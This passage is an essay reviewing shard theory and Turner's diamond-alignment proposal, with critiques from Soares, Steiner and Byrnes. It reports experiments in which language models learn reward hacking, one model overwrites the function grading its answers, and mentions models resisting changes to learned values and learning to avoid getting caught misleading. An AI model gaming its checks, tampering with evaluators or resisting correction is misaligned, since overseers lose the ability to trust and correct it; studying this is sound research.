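In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied a network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned the same rewards.

When the cheese was somewhere other than the top right, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right, depending on the maze. Turner's group also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers could sometimes send the mouse to a place with no cheese by editing the activity in those channels. Their control was only partial because the network represented the goal in several places.

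Turner had suspected that real networks develop several motives that depend on the situation, and he saw this result as evidence. The experiment fits the critics' view equally well, because the top right corner was only a proxy for the cheese and became a goal of its own. But nobody had trained this mouse the way Turner would train the robot. It had no pretrained concept of cheese, and it never practised on mazes where the cheese was away from the corner. The study therefore shows that proxies can survive alongside the intended goal when nothing in training separates them, but not how well contrast cases would have worked.

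### Correct answers that taught cheating

In 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner tested whether correct labels are enough. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems and the tests its code had to pass. One test for each problem was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by cheating with code that treated the wrong test as a special case, which is a form of reward hacking.

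The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest ones, which left 146 examples. They then removed the instruction to cheat and trained the model on these examples, including its written reasoning. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than before, although every answer it had learned from was honest. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, cheating fell.

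The reasoning in the training examples probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered working around the wrong test but still wrote correct code. Training strengthened both the habit of considering the workaround and the habit of giving the honest answer.

Commenters suggested several other explanations:

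- **Cheating may have slipped through the filter.** Azarbal checked many of the examples by hand, found two or three that another language model had missed, and removed them before training.
- **The filter may have favoured problems where cheating is unnatural.** Talking about cheating might be the most cheating-minded thing a model can do on such problems, so the examples would still push it that way. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this effect, because it often yields an honest answer even where cheating is common.
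- **The model may have absorbed the missing instruction.** Text written under an instruction carries traces of it, and training on that text without the instruction can teach a model to act as if it were still there. This seems right to me, but it is mostly another description of the same effect.
- **The traces may be hidden ones that only the same model can pick up.** The researchers checked this by training other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than copies trained with the instruction left in, so hidden traces can't be the whole story.

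Turner saw the result as support for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He had withdrawn that idea as a general claim about policy gradients in 2022, and this experiment doesn't fully re-establish it. The researchers used no rewards in the training step. They trained the model to reproduce selected text, which included the suspicious reasoning. As one commenter pointed out, making a line of written reasoning more likely is different from strengthening the hidden process that produced an action. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help distinguish these two effects, and Azarbal agreed that it would be a valuable test.

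Even so, the result supports Turner's broader view that the behaviour trainers approve of doesn't determine what a model learns. It also makes the diamond plan harder. A robot might approach a diamond because it wants the diamond or because it expects to please the trainers, and the same correct reward could strengthen either motive. Turner's early start is meant to prevent this, but a large pretrained model may already have thoughts about its trainers. In the coding experiment the researchers could read the model's reasoning, but the robot wouldn't write its reasoning down, so its trainers would need tools for reading the network itself. Penalizing suspicious reasoning isn't a simple fix for language models either, because it may teach them to hide that reasoning.

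When the rewards are wrong, a model can quickly learn to exploit them. In a separate experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on tasks where it could overwrite the function that evaluated its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, it was trying to tamper with the function in nearly every case, even when its answer was correct. This is the dangerous kind of error Wentworth described.

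### From theory to experiments

Turner had more to write about shard theory but stopped before getting past what he called the 101-level material. He was burned out, felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and was tired of people who didn't seem to understand the theory telling him that everyone already knew it. More theory also seemed less important when he hadn't confirmed even his basic suspicions about real networks. He decided to run experiments instead, and the maze study was one of the first.

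When Turner later looked back on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he still considered it his most important post of 2022, but he was less attached to the project of predicting which shards will form and making sure they aren't directed at the wrong things. He no longer expected networks that are agents in their own right, with goals built in by training, like the robot in the diamond story. He expected the most influential AIs to be language models connected to tools and surrounding software, with the language model itself acting more like a tool.

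## Would the value survive further training and self-reflection?

If early training gives the AI a strong diamond shard, the shard must still survive the rest of the curriculum and then a period in which the AI studies and rewrites itself. Turner argues that steady rewards during the curriculum give the shard and its concept of a diamond "job security". Later, he argues, the AI will refuse changes that would make it care less about diamonds, because it foresees that they would lead to fewer diamonds. But the AI can't refuse a change it doesn't foresee, so until it can foresee such changes, the shard's survival depends on the rewards.

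### Whether rewards keep the shard in charge

One reader of Turner's proposal put a worry about the first argument into a formula. In a situation o, each shard i is active to some degree aᵢ(o) and gives every possible action a score fᵢ(o). The network adds up the scores, weighted by how active each shard is, and turns the totals into probabilities:

probabilities of actions = softmax(Σ aᵢ(o) × fᵢ(o))

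Suppose the diamond shard is almost fully active everywhere and the AI meets a new kind of maze. Training could teach the diamond shard to solve the maze, or it could reduce that shard's activity in mazes and build a separate maze shard that has nothing to do with diamonds. Either change would earn the reward, and the second may be easier if the diamond shard has already become complicated. If training took the second route on enough tasks, the diamond shard could lose all its influence, even though every maze had a diamond at the end.

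Turner didn't find this especially plausible and thought it was a matter of degree. The AI can have some shards for mazes and games that work without the diamond shard, provided it still cares enough about diamonds to make them. People who take up a fun new activity don't usually lose their other values. This comparison is only mildly reassuring, because mazes and chess would make up most of the AI's training.

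The same reader pointed out that the AI would keep its concept of a diamond anyway, because the concept helps it predict the world. The rewards therefore have to preserve the connection between the concept and the AI's choices, since an AI could know exactly what diamonds are and have no interest in them. Turner also agreed with the commenter who doubted the "job security" argument, saying that it might not work.

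### Path dependence in large networks

Another commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* argued that Turner's main tool is path dependence, or how much a network's early learning affects the end result. The commenter suspected that this effect is strong in small networks and nearly vanishes in very large ones. In a larger network, each update moves the weights less, so the network stays in a region where the effects of different updates roughly add up and their order hardly matters.

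The commenter pictures a very large network as something close to an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns some probability to every hypothesis that fits the data. If one piece of evidence doubles the odds of a hypothesis and another halves them, such a learner ends up with the same odds whichever comes first. The diamond shard would therefore gain no advantage from having formed early, and any other shard that fitted the rewards equally well would grow alongside it.

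The commenter was unsure about much of this. Engineers usually train larger networks on more data, which might restore the path dependence. Larger updates might also restore it. But Turner's story needs only a little reward data at the start, because most of the learning has already happened in pretraining. The commenter also described how Turner could be right. Successful shards might take over parts of the network from unsuccessful ones, which would help them grow faster and take over still more. Even so, it seemed "too good to be true" to the commenter that real training would depart from ideal learning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for it to fail, and that an effective learning algorithm may well have properties people want, especially if human learning has them too.

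The Bayesian comparison also leaves out something that favours early habits. A policy gradient learns only from what the agent does, and an agent with a strong habit rarely tries anything else. For a robot that chooses between a diamond habit and a rival habit, the expected REINFORCE update to the weight behind the diamond habit is

learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (reward for diamond habit − reward for rival)

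where p is the probability that the robot follows the diamond habit. Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the rival habit earns 0.1 more each time. The table shows how long the robot takes to become equally likely to follow either habit.

| Starting probability of the diamond habit | Trials until the two are equal |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 130 |
| 99% | about 1,100 |
| 99.9% | about 10,000 |

In this toy model, early training delays the loss of the diamond habit for a long time but doesn't prevent it, and ten thousand trials is not many for an AI that must learn chess and much else. If the two habits instead earn the same reward, the expected change in the diamond habit is zero, and if the diamond habit earns more, it grows. Turner's curriculum is supposed to keep the AI in these safer cases by putting a diamond at every reward, but fake diamonds that fool the trainers would create a rival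 habit that earns more.

Language models provide some evidence that early habits persist. In the Countdown-Code study of March 2026, models picked up reward hacking from fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples contained it, and the habit resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. But reward hacking is a way of earning reward, so the later training favoured the habit. The result fits Turner's claim that a motive can last while it keeps earning reward, but it doesn't show that a motive would survive when rewards favour acting against it, which is a much harder test. It is also a warning to trainers, because a very small share of the data was enough to instil a lasting habit that nobody would have wanted.

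### Which values win when the AI reflects

Soares expected the plan to go wrong once the AI began to think about its own values, even if it had acquired a diamond shard by then. He argued that the result depends heavily on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. Many people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one after another, but could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about people they can't see, or might decide that they had been caring too much about the people in front of them.

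People who reflect on their values don't always side with their strongest feeling. Soares gives the example of a person who really enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. On reflection, the person may side with the unease. An AI could likewise side against a diamond shard that had dominated its behaviour.

Turner thought that the argument about value drift also applied to self-reflection and further training. An AI whose values are dominated by diamonds would reject any new set of goals that led to no diamonds. Turner also thought that a value's loudness helps it survive somewhat, since people are more likely to endorse what they enjoy. The mockery in Soares's example loses because it directly conflicts with other values, such as kindness and empathy. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples would compete only for materials and energy, which they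 could trade. For example, one kind of comet might be better for making diamonds and another for making staples.

A commenter on this exchange offered a different reason to expect the diamond shard to lose. Reflection is a skill, and some shards will be more closely tied to it than others. A shard for doing science or seeking power would be part of how the AI makes plans, so it would have an advantage when the AI first examined itself. The commenter compared the other shards to an urge to eat ice cream on seeing some. A person treats this urge as a fact about themselves to plan around, not as a sign that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good, and the AI might see its pull towards diamonds the same way.

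Turner's best guess was that any shard strong enough for the AI to endorse would get a share of the final settlement roughly proportional to its strength. A fear of spiders might be too weak. On this guess, a diamond shard with a tenth of the total strength would get about a tenth of what the AI controls, though it could get nothing if the commenter is right.

Turner's answer works if the diamond shard is in control when the AI chooses its final values, but much of Soares and the commenter's doubt is about whether it would be. Turner accepted that the process was sensitive in some ways and needed more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. Another commenter suggested treating self-reflection as one more training task and rewarding the AI when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. By that stage, though, the AI could reach that conclusion just to collect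 the reward.

The AI might also fail to notice that its values are changing. A person can see that heroin would create a strong new desire and stay away from it. But political opinions can shift with the surrounding culture through many small changes, none of which causes much inner conflict. Further training could change a shard just as gradually. Turner's AI would have backups to compare itself with, but only after it had learned to use them.

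### How a reflex becomes a negotiator

The values handshake, in which the AI's shards settle on one set of goals, requires shards that can bargain, but a shard starts as little more than a reflex. One commenter complained that shard theory describes simple reflexes and negotiating agents with beliefs and desires, but includes almost nothing about how one becomes the other. AI researchers already expected systems to start as collections of crude rules and become rational agents, but didn't know how that would happen. In the commenter's view, shard theory leaves the same transition unexplained, but places it in the shards inside the AI.

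Turner thought the gap was smaller than this but still substantial. Turner and Pope's account of the middle begins with a baby who has learned to grab juice in front of it. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn around, sees it and drinks. The reward strengthens both turning around and grabbing, and links them to the thought "the juice is behind me". After many such episodes, the baby can string actions together based on the results it expects. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so learning also favours plans that take several shards into account.

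This is a reasonable sketch of how planning begins, but a baby that can plan to get juice is far less capable than a mind that can negotiate a settlement among its own desires. Turner was working on a more precise version in pseudocode and was unsure in which ways shards are like agents. Another critic thought shard theorists were neglecting their most interesting question, which is how simple rules combine into larger parts with goals of their own. For example, a person's many small habits of caring about others can grow into a single commitment to maximizing everyone's welfare. If diamond-related habits combined like this, the diamond shard would be better able to defend itself. But power-seeking habits could combine too, and shard theory doesn't predict which would combine first.

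### Plans that fool the AI's own values

An AI that kept its diamond shard could still be misled by it if some plan activated its concept of a diamond without producing any diamonds. Turner expected the AI not to seek out such plans, because it would first have to know how its values work, and would then also see that the search wouldn't get it any diamonds. Turner compared such a search to looking for a plan in which you get shot while falsely believing that you have solved all the world's problems.

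The commenter who questioned this argument replied with a parallel case. A person who wants to help others might consider thinking much longer and harder about how to do it, but predict that this would lead them to waste their life on philosophy or give their money to a cause backed by a clever but bad argument. By Turner's reasoning, they should refuse to think harder. The commenter worried that careful thought, carried far enough, becomes a search for arguments that trick the thinker.

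The more plans an AI considers, the more likely it is to choose one that fools it, even if it doesn't want to be fooled. Suppose one plan in a million is a trick that the AI would rate above every honest plan, and the AI samples plans at random and chooses the one it rates highest. It has a 0.1% chance of falling for a trick if it considers 1,000 plans, and a chance of over 99.99% if it considers 10 million.

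Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for plans they overrate and that an AI might do so a little by accident, but claimed that intelligent agents want to avoid this and will take precautions. In one of Turner's examples, a quirk of the diamond shard makes it overrate plans for creating certain "bacteria diamonds". The AI knows about the quirk and predicts that if it worked out such a plan in detail, it would choose that plan and wouldn't get real diamonds, so it never works the plan out. Turner hadn't found a general rule for which highly rated plans an agent would decline to examine, but thought the problem was tractable.

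Turner is convincing about deliberate self-deception and the commenter about exhaustive search, but Turner's AI would do neither. Its shards would generate and revise plans, so it would mostly consider plans related to things it already wanted. That should keep it away from many of the tricks, but it can only take precautions against quirks it knows about. A superintelligence would also consider far more plans than any person does, including very strange ones.

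### When the values should stop changing

In Turner's proposal, the AI eventually takes control of its own training and locks in its values. In *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, Steiner points out that this has to happen at the right time. An AI that starts to reflect too early will lock in simple goals that nobody wants, such as being near shiny objects, while one that starts too late will already have begun to exploit mistakes in the reward. Trainers don't know when the right moment is or how to make the AI reflect then. Steiner assumes that a solution exists in principle but sees no guarantee that people will find it in time.

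Turner suggested that values might form robustly. Steiner answered that a process is robust only to particular kinds of variation, and that trainers who think about the problem in the wrong terms will make some choices to which the result isn't robust. Their chances of success fall exponentially with the number of such choices. For example, if each choice independently has an 80% chance of being good enough, the chance that all of them are is 33% for five choices and 11% for ten.

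A supporter of shard theory objected that reflective people don't lock in their values, since they change their moral views as they learn. Steiner replied that some locking in is necessary to keep an agent from starting to maximize its reward, much as people avoid heroin because they know how strongly it would affect their brains. People usually manage this, but that doesn't show that an AI would.

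Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, describes a similar dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He considers an AI with two learning processes. One learns facts and uses them to make plans. The other adjusts the AI's desires to fit the reward, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The longer the second process runs, the better the AI's desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. An AI rewarded when people give it positive feedback might eventually force them to do so. If the second process stops early, the AI may be left with desires that depend on accidents of its training.

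Byrnes cites Turner's plan as a hopeful case, in which the AI stops the process to protect its good desires, much as a person might refuse to try cigarettes for fear of getting addicted. But an AI with bad desires has the same reason to protect them from correction, and researchers have already seen language models resist changes to values they acquired in earlier training. Byrnes also thinks that self-protection is only a strong default. A man campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. Yet many people welcome the way their desires change with age, and an AI might have some desires that lead it to accept changes to its own desires.

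Steiner's version of the problem suggests that there is a good moment to stop training, between too early and too late. Byrnes gives a reason to doubt this for some goals. Trainers might want an AI to learn "don't be misleading", but "don't get caught being misleading" fits their rewards at least as well. Byrnes expects the AI to learn not to get caught first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them. In that case, the AI would be learning the wrong goal from the first update, and stopping sooner wouldn't help. Diamonds are an easier case, since Turner's robot has the right concept before it receives any reward.

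Byrnes suggests that human compassion avoids the dilemma by updating selectively. People learn what compassion is from others who are physically present, and they mostly don't unlearn it when those others are away. This would explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when they wouldn't be caught. A commenter replied that for most of history, people lived alongside slaves and watched them suffer without seeing anything wrong, so human compassion may be a poor model to copy. It would also be hard to copy in Turner's robot, because a policy gradient adjusts a single network in which desires and beliefs are mixed. Byrnes's AI stores them separately, so engineers could slow down changes to one without affecting the other.

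Byrnes thinks the greatest danger of stopping early is that the AI's concepts will keep changing after its desires have stopped changing. A goal such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology could create situations that fit some of them very well and others badly. A person can keep consulting their feelings about such a situation, but an AI without those feelings might pick an answer almost at random, or drop the old concept for new ones it doesn't care about. One remedy would be a goal so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous, but Byrnes doesn't know of one that is also safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful for protecting society from other AIs. Diamonds might be a precise enough goal, but in Turner's story the AI that wants them kills everyone.
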